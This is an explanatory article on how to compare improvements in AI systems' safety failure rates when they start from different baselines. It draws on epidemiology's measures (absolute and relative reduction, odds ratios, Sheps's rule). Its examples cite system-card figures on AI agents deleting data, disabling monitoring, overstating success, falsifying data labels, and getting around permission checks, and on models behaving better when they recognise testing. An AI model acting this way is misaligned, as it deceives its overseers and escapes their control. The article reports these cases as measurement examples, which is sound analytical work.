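# Comparing improvement between AI systems that start from different failure rates

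## Failure rates, baselines and the question of which system improved more

Developers and outside testers commonly describe the safety of an AI system by its failure rate, which is the share of outputs, requests or tasks in which the system does the harmful or unwanted thing that the tester is counting. When two systems start from about the same rate, it is easy to see which improved more. It is harder when one starts at 40% and the other at 2%, because the usual measures of improvement (the fall in percentage points, the fall as a proportion of the starting rate, and the fall per year) can rank the two systems differently even when calculated correctly. Someone who claims that one system "improved more" has chosen one of these measures, often without saying which.

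### What a failure rate counts

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened, both counted over a stated period. *Measures of Risk*, a lesson in an epidemiology textbook from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), similarly defines a rate as the frequency of an event in a defined population over a specified time. The lesson adds that some epidemiologists use the word only for quantities per unit of time, such as 70 new cases of breast cancer per 1,000 women per year. If 20 of 130 people fall ill after a picnic, the "attack rate" of about 15% has no unit of time and is strictly a proportion. Most failure rates from tests of AI systems are also proportions. The date of a test still matters because developers change their systems, and a rate measured in March may describe a model that nobody uses in September.

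The numerator depends on the judge, the person or model that labels each output as a failure or not. In red teaming, where testers try to draw out harmful outputs, the standard figure is the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the fraction of attacks judged successful, and treats it as an estimate of an underlying quantity, much as survival among the patients in a trial is an estimate of survival among patients in general. A system that fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts has an observed rate of 2%, but it could easily have failed on 15 or 26 of another 1,000 prompts from the same source.

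The denominator of a failure rate needs as much scrutiny as the numerator. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear among about 0.07% of users active in a given week and in about 0.01% of messages. These figures describe users rather than model failures, but failure rates can shift in the same way. Changing the denominator from users to messages changes the figure about sevenfold, even though the conversations are the same.

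A good denominator also excludes occasions on which the event could not have happened. *Measures of Risk* gives the example of ovarian cancer, for which the population at risk excludes men. Similarly, if a tester counts the times a chatbot helped with chemical weapons and divides by all requests, including those for recipes and spreadsheets, the rate will be tiny almost regardless of how the chatbot handles the few requests about chemical weapons.

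### Chosen test prompts and ordinary use

Testers often pick prompts that they expect to cause failures. OpenAI says it does this because the conversations of concern are rare in ordinary use, and a test on which a model already does almost perfectly leaves no room to measure progress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new mental-health tests built around cases in which the company's existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Failure rates on these tests are high by design, and OpenAI warns that they do not represent average traffic.

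The two kinds of rate can differ widely. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at the same company, compares test results with rates in actual ChatGPT traffic for nine categories of disallowed content. The test prompts came from real users and had previously led a model to misbehave. On these prompts, GPT-5.4 failed 21.0% of the time in the harassment category. In ordinary use, the rate was 63.4 per 100,000 replies, or about 0.06%, roughly 330 times lower.

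A constant gap of that sort would do little harm to comparisons of improvement, because both rates would fall together. They often moved apart:

| Category and change of model | Failure rate on chosen prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 53.0 → 88.7 |

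In 16 of 27 such comparisons, results on the chosen prompts matched the direction of change in use. The mismatches don't by themselves show that the tests were wrong, because the failure rate in use depends on what people ask as well as on the model. A model can fail more often on hard prompts while receiving fewer of them. The evidence also comes from one company, which used another of its own models as the judge. Still, it is enough to show that a fall in the failure rate on chosen prompts can't be assumed to mean an equal fall, or any fall, for users.

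OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plainer account of the same research, recommends targeted tests for severe failures that hardly ever occur, and samples of ordinary conversations for estimating how often more common failures occur. OpenAI's sampling method could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Baseline and exposure

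The baseline is the failure rate at the start of the period under comparison, so it depends partly on which start is chosen. OpenAI compared its October 2025 update of GPT-5 with two earlier models. In challenging mental-health conversations, clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from the update than from GPT-4o. In an automated test, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% with the previous version of GPT-5 to 92% with the update, so the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%. The same model can therefore be described as a 39% or an 89% improvement. The two comparisons used different judges as well as different baselines, so they do not isolate the effect of the starting point.

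Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, counted in requests, hours or miles. Epidemiologists use the word differently, to mean contact with a suspected cause of disease, as in the variable "exposed yes/no" in CDC's *Lesson 3*. A closer equivalent to amount of use in their field is the person-year, which is one person observed for one year. They add up person-years to get the total time in which people could have fallen ill.

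The number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by exposure, the number of requests a system handles. A rate of 0.8% means 8 failures in 1,000 requests and 80,000 in ten million. Exposure also affects which failures anyone sees. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may respond safely throughout a small trial but reveal dangerous information once it processes billions of requests. A clean result on 1,000 prompts is therefore weak evidence about a system with very many users.

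### Two systems that improved

In an invented example, system A fails on 40% of test prompts at the start and 20% one year later. System B fails on 2% at the start and 0.8% two years later. Testers give each system 1,000 prompts at each date. We assume for now that the prompts are equally difficult and the judge equally strict every time.

| | System A | System B | Larger improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
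| Failures per 1,000 prompts | 400 → 200 | 20 → 8 | |
| Time between tests | 1 year | 2 years | |
| Absolute reduction | 20 percentage points | 1.2 percentage points | A |
| Relative reduction | 50% | 60% | B |
| Annual rate of reduction | 50% | about 37% | A |

The absolute reduction is the baseline minus the later rate, and the relative reduction is that difference divided by the baseline. The annual rate of reduction is the constant yearly percentage fall that would reduce the baseline to the later rate. B's annual rate of reduction is 37%, not 30%, because the second year's fall starts from a lower failure rate than the first year's.

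### Four things "improved more" can mean

Someone who cares about harm may want to know how many failures the change avoided, which depends on both the absolute reduction in the failure rate and how much the system is used. On 1,000 prompts, A had 200 fewer failures and B had 12 fewer. But suppose A handled one million requests a year and B handled 100 million, and the test rates held in ordinary use (a generous assumption, given the OpenAI figures). A would then produce 200,000 fewer failures a year than at its baseline rate, and B 1.2 million fewer.

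An engineer may care more about the relative reduction in each system's failures, which was 60% for B and 50% for A. The relative reduction is a fair way to compare the effects of two safety methods if each method removes a fixed share of whatever failures exist, but it is a poor way to estimate how many people benefited.

B's failure rate fell by a larger proportion but took twice as long to do so, and A's fell faster per year. Speed matters when deciding whether a system is likely to reach an acceptable level by some date, although a rate of progress over one or two years may not continue. Two test dates for each system are not enough to distinguish a steady fall from a single sudden one.

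The hardest of the four questions is how well each developer did given its starting point. The table does not include an answer, and none can be calculated from these four failure rates. A's developer may have fixed crude faults that any competent team would have fixed in a month, or B's developer may have merely kept running an inherited method that already worked. Judging the effort requires other evidence, such as what other developers achieved from a similar baseline or how quickly the same system was improving beforehand.

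A fifth question is which system is safer now, and the answer depends on current failure rates. Every measure favors B, because A fails on 20% of prompts and B on only 0.8%, a 25-fold difference. People easily mistake "improved more" for "safer", so a buyer who ranks systems by improvement alone may prefer a less safe one. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) followed four families of models that accept both text and images across successive releases. The Pixtral models remained the riskiest family even though their overall attack success rate fell by a reported 7%. The rate of the Claude models rose by 10%, but they were still the safest.

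Large groups of models can also differ in failure rate while improving at a similar pace. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) covers 26 proprietary models and 46 open-weight ones, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. In both groups, newer models tended to violate safety requirements less often. The two trend lines were roughly parallel, with violation rates lower for the proprietary models throughout. The decline was consistent for the Claude and GPT families but weaker or irregular for Gemini and Qwen.

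### Why medicine and demography got there first

Physicians and demographers had to make these comparisons long before anyone evaluated AI systems, because the groups they compare rarely start from the same risk. A treatment that halves the risk of death saves 20 lives per 100 patients if 40 would otherwise have died, but only one if 2 would have died. Comparing two treatments tested on such different patients raises the same problem as comparing Systems A and B. Demographers face it when they compare a country that has brought down a very high death rate with one where few people were dying early to begin with.

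Even the denominator was disputed in the nineteenth century. Iezzoni recounts in *100 Apples Divided by 15 Red Herrings* that Florence Nightingale argued in 1863 that London hospitals were dangerous, citing mortality above 90% in 24 of them against an average of 13% in rural hospitals. The statistician William Farr had calculated these rates by dividing a year's deaths by the number of inpatients on a single day. A hospital with 200 inpatients on that day, 2,000 over the year and 180 deaths would have a mortality of 90% by his method, but 9% if the deaths were divided by the number of patients treated that year. The distortion grows with patient turnover, so it can change hospitals' rankings as well as their rates.

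Farr also disagreed with the physician Thurnam about how to calculate asylum recovery rates, as the nineteenth-century review *On Insanity* describes. Farr divided recoveries by discharges, while Thurnam divided them by admissions. If an asylum admits 100 patients, discharges 60 and counts 30 of those as recovered, its recovery rate is 50% by Farr's method and 30% by Thurnam's. Farr argued that the remaining patients would probably leave in the same proportions as those before them. Thurnam objected that the patients who stay behind are much less curable. His point seems stronger, and it means that an asylum could look better under Farr's method by keeping its hard cases.

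The debate over how to judge national progress resembles the question of which AI system improved more. The United Nations' Millennium Development Goals, which ran until 2015, included cutting the death rate of children under five by two thirds, and observers commonly judged countries by whether they would reach such targets. Fukuda-Parr, Greenstein and Stewart (2013), in *How Should MDG Success and Failure be Judged*, argue that the pace of progress is a better criterion. An earlier working paper, *How should MDG Implementation be Measured*, judges implementation by whether governments' commitment to the goals led to faster progress. By that test, even the celebrated success in expanding access to safe water looked doubtful, because access improved at a faster rate in only a third of the countries.

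## Absolute and relative reduction

With p₀ for the baseline and p₁ for the later failure rate, the two simplest measures of improvement are:

- absolute reduction = p₀ − p₁
- relative reduction = (p₀ − p₁) / p₀

System A's failure rate fell from 40% to 20%, an absolute reduction of 20 percentage points and a relative reduction of 50%. System B's fell from 2% to 0.8%, an absolute reduction of 1.2 points and a relative reduction of 60%. The relative reduction equals 1 minus the risk ratio, which is the later failure rate divided by the baseline rate. B's risk ratio is 0.4, so 40% of its original failures remain.

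The same absolute reduction is a larger percentage when the baseline is lower. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, the failure rate on its difficult test prompts fell by 5.3 points in three separate categories:

| Category | Failure rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening harassment | 34.7% → 29.4% | 5.3 points | 15% |
| Non-violent hate | 20.0% → 14.7% | 5.3 points | 27% |
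| Sexual content involving minors | 9.4% → 4.1% | 5.3 points | 56% |

A reader who saw only the last column would think the update helped the third category almost four times as much as the first, while one who saw only the middle column would think it helped all three equally.

### Requests per failure avoided

Doctors often convert the absolute reduction into the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must be treated, on average, to prevent one bad outcome. It equals 1 divided by the absolute reduction written as a proportion. For an AI system, the equivalent is how many requests the improved version must handle, on average, to produce one fewer failure than the old version would have. This is 1/0.20, or 5 requests, for A and 1/0.012, or about 83 requests, for B.

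This form makes costs easy to work out. If a safeguard adds one cent per request, avoiding one failure costs about 5 cents on A and 83 cents on B. B's relative reduction is larger, but most of its requests would have succeeded without the safeguard.

Averaging these numbers gives the wrong answer. The mean of 5 and 83 is 44, but if requests are split evenly between A and B, the average absolute reduction is 10.6 points, or one failure avoided every 9.4 requests. The safe procedure is to average the absolute reductions first and then take the reciprocal. The number also has a different meaning when a system gets worse. In the same GPT-5 update, the failure rate for extremist content rose from 6.7% to 7.5%, which is one extra failure per 125 prompts. Medicine calls this the number needed to harm.

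Multiplying the absolute reduction by the number of requests gives the number of failures avoided, which is why B avoided more failures than A when it handled 100 million requests to A's 1 million. A's absolute reduction is about 17 times B's (20/1.2), so B avoids more failures whenever it handles more than about 17 times as many requests. At 100 times as many, B also still produces more failures after improvement, 800,000 to A's 200,000.

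### The argument for counting failures avoided

The case for the absolute reduction rests on a short argument:

1. Every failure does the same amount of harm.
2. The purpose of making a system safer is to have less harm.
3. So the value of an improvement is proportional to the number of failures it avoids.
4. The number of failures avoided is the absolute reduction multiplied by exposure.
5. So, at equal exposure, the larger absolute reduction is the larger improvement.

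The argument is valid, and it explains why a fall from 40% to 20% seems to matter more than a fall from 2% to 0.8%. A person who encounters a failure is no better off for how common or rare such failures used to be. Step 5 applies only when exposure is equal. Otherwise, the total from step 4 is the figure to use.

The first premise is the weak one. Applied to the GPT-5 figures above, it implies that avoiding a threatening message is worth exactly as much as avoiding sexual content about a child, which few people would accept.

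The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, contains figures that show how much depends on this premise. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had both GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol produce the next turn of each. An automated monitor then graded any misbehaviour by severity. Overstating success is typical of the low grades. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system.

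| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Tasks per flag avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% | 5.84 points | 30% | 17 |
| Severity 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% | 0.072 points | 53% | about 1,390 |

If every flag counts equally, nearly all the improvement is in the milder group, where Astra had about 3,170 fewer flagged tasks, compared with 39 fewer in the severe group. The severe group's improvement matters more only if one severe flag is more than about 81 times as bad as a mild one. The argument holds if failures are weighted by severity, because the total then measures harm instead of the number of failures, but someone has to choose the weights, and the ranking can depend on that choice.

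The harm a failure does can also depend on how many came before it. If a chatbot gives out working instructions for a weapon, the first leak may do most of the damage, because whoever receives the instructions can copy them. Cutting such leaks from 400 to 200 might then prevent very little harm, while cutting them from 8 to zero might prevent a great deal, even though the absolute reduction is much smaller. The assumption that every failure does equal harm is much closer to the truth for ordinary failures, such as rude replies or wrong refund amounts, that each affect a different customer.

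### Carrying a result to another baseline

The argument above concerns harm already avoided at a known baseline. But the absolute reduction is a poor guide for a developer deciding whether to use a safety method elsewhere, because the new users or the new model will usually have a different failure rate. For example, a method that cut System A's failure rate from 40% to 20% can't take 20 percentage points off a system that fails 2% of the time.

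The relative reduction can at least be applied to a new baseline. Suppose a filter catches 60% of harmful outputs regardless of who sends the request. It will cut a 2% failure rate to 0.8%. If B's users start sending riskier requests that would raise its unfiltered rate to 4%, the filter will cut that rate to 1.6%. The relative reduction stays at 60%, while the absolute reduction doubles from 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points and the number of requests per failure avoided drops from 83 to 42. A developer who knows the relative reduction and the new baseline can multiply them to predict the absolute reduction.

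This works only if the proportional effect is stable, which the arithmetic does not guarantee. A filter that catches crude failures and misses subtle ones will remove a smaller proportion of failures from a system whose remaining failures are mostly subtle.

The Astra card allows a rough check. OpenAI tested four models on simulated office work, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that invited mistakes such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval. This is one safety measure applied at four baselines:

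| Model | Without policy | With policy | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 12.5 points | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 10.8 points | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 7.8 points | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.4 points | 12% |

Among the three GPT-5.6 models, the relative reduction was fairly steady at 57% to 63%, while the absolute reduction ranged from 7.8 to 12.5 points. Assuming a constant relative reduction, one could have predicted Terra's result quite well from Luna's and Sol's. That assumption fails for Astra, which ended at 3.0%, whereas a 60% cut would have taken it to about 1.4%. Assuming a constant absolute reduction works even worse for Astra, since it predicts a negative failure rate.

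Astra may have improved less because it made fewer of the mistakes that the policy was best at preventing. The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, a fall of 81%, but cut its data leaks only from 14.1% to 8.8%, a fall of 38%. Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was only 6.8% before the policy, and its rate of data leaks barely changed, from 4.3% to 4.5%. OpenAI had also trained Astra to be careful before consequential actions, which may already have prevented some of the mistakes that the policy targets. The differences for Astra are small enough that chance could account for part of them.

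One table from one company can't show how often proportional effects are stable. But it is consistent with the explanation that a percentage reduction carries over well between systems that fail in similar ways, and less well to a system that fails in a different way.

### What a rational choice requires

The philosopher Jäntgen argues in *How to measure effect sizes for rational decision-making* that absolute measures are always at least as good as relative ones for choosing between treatments, and sometimes better. The paper opens with a trial which reported that the cholesterol drug simvastatin cut coronary deaths by 18%. The trial did not report the absolute reduction, which was 1.2 percentage points, the same as System B's. With a reduction of that size, about 83 patients would have to take the drug to prevent one death.

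The argument uses expected utility, the standard theory in which a rational person weighs each outcome by its probability. Take first the choice between a treatment and the alternative given to the control group in the same trial. The treatment is worth having if

absolute effect × value of the better outcome > extra cost of the treatment

where "cost" includes side effects. The relative effect does not appear in this condition, and it can't replace the absolute effect unless the baseline is also known. In Jäntgen's example, a treatment multiplies the chance of a good outcome by 1.25, and its costs are such that it must raise that chance by at least 10 points to be worthwhile. If the baseline chance is 50%, the gain is 12.5 points and the patient should take it. If the baseline is 30%, the gain is 7.5 points and the patient should not. The philosophers Sprenger and Stegenga had made this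 part of the argument in 2017. Jäntgen adds one exception: if the two treatments cost the same, knowing which has the better relative effect is enough.

Systems A and B resemble a harder case, in which two treatments come from two different trials. The chooser then needs the difference between the two final risks, and how much the effect measures help depends on what the chooser knows about the baselines:

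- If the chooser knows nothing about the baselines, neither measure is enough. Reductions of 20 points and 1.2 points are compatible with either system being the safer one.
- If the chooser knows both baselines, either measure will do, because each one then yields the final risks.
- If the chooser knows only that the two baselines are equal, the absolute reductions are enough and the relative ones may not be. The unknown baseline cancels when one absolute reduction is subtracted from the other.

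A buyer who compared A and B only on absolute reduction would be in the first situation, and could easily pick the system that fails 25 times as often. Jäntgen advises reporting absolute measures together with the underlying risks, or reporting only the risks.

Hoefer and Krauss, whom Jäntgen cites as opponents, recommended in 2021 that medical researchers report both absolute and relative measures. In practice, their position is close to Jäntgen's, because reporting both measures conveys the same information as reporting the two failure rates, apart from rounding. Readers can recover the baseline by dividing the absolute reduction by the relative reduction. For System B, 1.2 points divided by 60% gives 2%, and for simvastatin, 1.2 points divided by 18% gives about 6.7%. Both practices are better than reporting the relative reduction alone, which Jäntgen says most medical studies do.

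The formal result does little to weaken the case for relative reduction. Jäntgen assumes that the frequencies in a trial equal the probabilities the chooser faces, and calls this a substantial simplification. Relative effects are useful when that assumption fails, because the chooser must then work out what a result at one baseline implies at another. Jäntgen accepts that effect sizes, which include both absolute and relative measures, might carry over to new groups better than the underlying risks do, and that laypeople might reason better with them. The paper leaves open whether absolute or relative measures carry over better. Answering these questions requires evidence about treatments and readers, which decision theory can't provide.

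### How developers state their gains

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's default model now gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. The range combines three estimates from actual use, each comparing the updated GPT-5 with the version of 15 August. OpenAI also published results from difficult test conversations, and clinicians' comparisons with the older GPT-4o:

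| Type of conversation | Relative reduction in use | Failure rate in automated test | Relative reduction in test | Relative reduction against GPT-4o, clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73% → 8% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% → 9% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 50% → 3% | 94% | 42% |

The headline comes from the first column of percentages, the only one that compares the new version with the previous one in ordinary use. That column also has the least supporting data, because OpenAI gave no failure rates in use before or after the update. The test rates can't replace them, since OpenAI chose the test conversations for being likely to go wrong.

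The amount of harm avoided depends on the missing baseline. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in every million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the old model answered 20% of those badly, a 65% reduction means 65 fewer bad answers per million messages. If it answered 2% badly, the reduction means six or seven fewer. Both are consistent with the announcement, but the first avoids ten times as much harm.

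Even the ranking of the three areas is uncertain. Emotional reliance had the largest relative reduction, but signs of it appear in only 0.03% of messages. If the old model had failed on 10% of the messages in each area, the update would have prevented about 24 failures per million messages of all kinds for emotional reliance and about 33 for suicide and self-harm.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied OpenAI's user percentages by roughly 800 million weekly users and arrived at a rough figure of 1.2 million people a week who might show suicidal tendencies. Outsiders can't combine that figure with the 65% to estimate how many people received a better answer, because they don't have the failure rate.

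OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 are easier to check, at least for a reader who opens the full card. *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's short public version, says that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives the number of tasks but not the rates. The full card gives the counts, 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra, so a reader can work out both the absolute and relative reductions. The relative reduction is 53%, but if the flags are independent events, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 30% to 69%. The overview's wording is accurate, but "half as many" could also describe a fall from 40% to 20%, and a reader can't tell from the overview that higher-severity flags were already as rare as about one task in 740.

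The headline percentage also depends on which flags it counts. The milder flags, which were over a hundred times as common as the severe ones, fell by 30%. OpenAI had a good reason to lead with the severe flags, since the behavior they mark does more harm, but that choice also produced the larger percentage. In 9.6% of tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and this might have made Astra behave better than it would in real work. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such awareness, the reduction in severe flags was about 57%, so this check did not weaken the claim.

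Elsewhere, the card gives improvements only as multiples. Sol's rate of misleading statements about its coding work exceeded Astra's "by 4x", and its rate of failing to admit that a search tool was broken did so "by 10x". If these mean four and ten times as high, the relative reductions are 75% and 90%. A fall from 40% to 10% and a fall from 0.4% to 0.1% would both count as fourfold.

The same card gives a better example of reporting in its account of tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In a simulated research task, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. The absolute reduction is about 36 points and the relative reduction is 99.5%. With only 100 runs, Sol's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 45%, so the absolute reduction could be anywhere from about 27 to 45 points, but the relative reduction would stay above 99%. Apollo cautioned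 that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the testing period was short and the model often showed awareness of being tested.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Its executive summary describes most changes in words rather than numbers, including changes for the worse. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models, and was a "slight regression" from Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, though better than Mythos 5. This wording avoids the false impression that a percentage without a baseline can give, but "somewhat" could mean a tenth more failures or twice as many. The summary does give a rate for one group of problems, in which the model worked around safety controls or launched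 helper agents with permission checks disabled. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure helps someone estimate present risk, but it doesn't measure improvement without the corresponding rate for an earlier model.

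## Counting failures or successes, and the odds ratio

Every output is either a failure or a success, so a tester can report the relative change in either rate. System A's failure rate fell from 40% to 20%, so its success rate rose from 60% to 80%. System B's success rate rose from 98% to 99.2%.

| | System A | System B | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative fall in failures | 50% | 60% | B |
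| Relative rise in successes | 33% | 1.2% | A |

Both rows describe the same outputs. B's relative increase in the second row was bound to be small, because a success rate of 98% can rise by at most about 2% of itself. The absolute reduction does not depend on whether failures or successes are counted, since a 20-point drop in the failure rate is also a 20-point rise in the success rate.

Real announcements can also count either failures or successes. The 89% fall in failures on OpenAI's automated mental-health test could also be reported as 3.4 times as many acceptable responses. The economist William Easterly objected to the Millennium Development Goal for clean water because Africa's progress looked slower when officials counted people without clean water than when they counted people with it. The choice can also determine whether a gap between two systems seems to widen or narrow.

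### Sheps's rule for choosing what to count

The Canadian physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps took up the problem in a 1958 article for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, "Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?" Researchers had to decide "whether we shall count the failures or the successes", a line quoted in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023). She answered that the right denominator is the number of people the treatment could have affected, which depends on whether the treatment helps or harms.

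*Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2022) explains Sheps's two main examples. The first is the polio vaccine. If the vaccine never causes polio, it can only make a difference to people who would otherwise have caught the disease. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 unvaccinated children catch polio, and 30 of every 100,000 vaccinated children do. Cases fall by 70%, which is also the share of would-be cases that the vaccine prevented. The number of polio-free children rises by 0.07%, but this is not the fraction of any group whom the vaccine helped, because nearly all of those children would have stayed healthy anyway.

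In her second example, by contrast, smoking can only kill people who would otherwise have survived, so the informative figure is the relative fall in survivors. Sheps's rule is therefore to count failures when something reduces them and successes when something increases failures.

Systems A and B both improved, so under the rule we would count failures, which puts B ahead. The rule matters more when a system gets worse. When GPT-5's failure rate for extremist content rose from 6.7% to 7.5%, failures went up by 12%, but Sheps would have counted successes, which fell by 0.9%.

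The same example shows a weakness of the rule when it is used to track a system over time. If a bad update raises the failure rate from 2% to 4%, successes fall by about 2%. If the developer then withdraws the update, failures fall by 50%. The system is back where it started, but the record shows a small deterioration followed by a large improvement. This is less of a problem in medicine, where "untreated" is a natural starting point. Successive versions of an AI system have an order of release but no natural starting point.

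### A model in which one ratio stays constant

Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (*Shall we count the living or the dead?*, 2021) revived Sheps's rule and gave it a causal model. They wanted to apply a trial's result to patients with a different baseline, so they looked for conditions under which a measure stays the same when the baseline changes.

In their model, people have hidden traits, or "switches", that determine whether a treatment works on them. One of their examples is penicillin for a streptococcal throat infection, which can lead to rheumatic fever. Some patients have a strain of the bacterium that penicillin reliably defeats. Let s be the share of patients with such a strain, and assume that it is the same among those who would develop rheumatic fever without treatment as among the rest. A treated patient then gets the fever only if they would have got it untreated and their strain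 is not one that penicillin defeats:

p₁ = p₀ × (1 − s)

Dividing the new risk by the baseline risk p₀ gives a risk ratio of 1 − s at every baseline. With s at 60%, a 40% risk falls to 16% and a 2% risk falls to 0.8%. The filter described earlier keeps its relative reduction at 60% in the same way.

For a harmful treatment, let h be the share of people with a trait that makes the treatment harm them. A person then escapes harm only if they would have escaped it anyway and lack the trait:

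1 − p₁ = (1 − p₀) × (1 − h)

Here the constant quantity is the survival ratio, which is the later success rate divided by the earlier one (epidemiologists use the name even when the outcome isn't death). Colnet and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary trial of Russian roulette, in which one player in six dies from the game and some die of other causes before the trial ends. The survival ratio is 5/6 however many players would have died anyway. If 1% would have died anyway, the game raises deaths to 17.5%, a risk ratio of 17.5. If 50% would have died anyway, it raises deaths to 58.3%, a risk ratio of only 1.17. The increase in deaths is also smaller in the second case, at 8.3 percentage points instead of 16.5.

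The choice can matter in real decisions. An Israeli study found that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, by 3.2. For a patient with a baseline risk of 1%, a constant risk ratio predicts a 3.2% risk after vaccination, while a constant survival ratio predicts about 1.003%. Huitfeldt and colleagues think the second figure is much more realistic, but note it could be too low if people already prone to myocarditis are also more likely to react to the vaccine.

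The model makes two strong assumptions, that the treatment works in only one direction and that the switches are unrelated to the baseline risk. An AI safety update could easily violate both. It may cause new failures while fixing old ones, and it may fix crude failures more often than subtle ones.

The argument for preferring these kinds of switch over others is also specific to biology. Huitfeldt and colleagues suggest an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors never took penicillin, so a gene that causes an allergy to it could spread without harming them, whereas a gene that prevented every allergy in people who avoid penicillin would long ago have become universal. Nothing comparable happened to language models. A more modest point does carry over, which is that a safety fix often works by catching some share of would-be failures. It's hard to think of a fix that would raise successes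 by 33% at every baseline, since that would give B a success rate of 130%.

The paper doesn't apply its argument for the risk ratio to deaths from all causes, because no treatment prevents every way of dying. The argument has a similar limit for a broad AI failure rate that mixes leaked data, false claims and dangerous instructions, because fixing one kind of failure leaves the others in place.

### Odds and log-odds

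The odds ratio gives the same comparison whether one counts failures or successes. Odds are failures divided by successes, or p/(1 − p) for a failure rate p. At a 40% failure rate there are 40 failures for every 60 successes, so the odds are 0.667. The odds ratio divides the later odds by the earlier odds:

odds ratio = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀/(1 − p₀)]

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of failure | 0.667 → 0.250 | 0.0204 → 0.0081 |
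| Odds ratio for failure | 0.375 | 0.395 |
| Odds ratio for success | 2.67 | 2.53 |
| Log-odds of failure | −0.41 → −1.39 | −3.89 → −4.82 |
| Change in log-odds | −0.98 | −0.93 |

Counting successes instead of failures inverts every fraction in the formula, so the result is 1 divided by the original odds ratio. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, only changes sign when failures and successes are swapped. It has no upper or lower limit. A fall of one unit in the log-odds takes a failure rate from 50% to 27%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

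A smaller odds ratio means a larger improvement, so A is now slightly ahead of B, although B had the larger relative reduction in failures. The odds ratio equals the risk ratio divided by the survival ratio, so it is 0.5/1.33 for A and 0.4/1.012 for B. The rise in A's success rate lowers its odds ratio substantially, while B's success rate had almost no room to rise.

The difference between 0.375 and 0.395 deserves little weight. B's figures rest on 20 failures in the first 1,000 prompts and 8 in the second, so sampling error alone leaves its odds ratio anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.90 and its relative reduction anywhere from roughly 10% to 82%. The data don't establish which system improved more on either measure, and the reversal comes from how the two measures are calculated.

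To find what an odds ratio means for users, one has to convert it back to a failure rate:

p₁ = (odds ratio × p₀) / (1 − p₀ + odds ratio × p₀)

An odds ratio of 0.375 gives these results:

| Baseline | Later failure rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.76% | 62% |
| 10% | 4% | 60% |
| 40% | 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 77% | 14% |

When failures are rare, the odds are almost the same as the failure rate, so 1 minus the odds ratio is close to the relative reduction, but the two can differ widely when failures are common. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* gives an example in which 78% of patients without a rapid diagnostic test received antibiotics. The odds ratio for the test was 0.50, which a hurried reader could take to mean half as many prescriptions. The risk ratio was 0.82, so antibiotic use was only 18% lower with the test.

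Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, compared odds ratios with risk ratios in trials that five leading medical journals had published in 2008. Of 193 trials with a yes-or-no primary outcome, 24 reported an odds ratio for that outcome. In five of those 24, about a fifth, the odds ratio differed from the risk ratio by more than 100%. Knol and colleagues warn that the discrepancy can become substantial once the outcome's rate reaches 10%, and AI tests built from difficult prompts often have failure rates well above that.

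### Why pooled odds ratios can mislead

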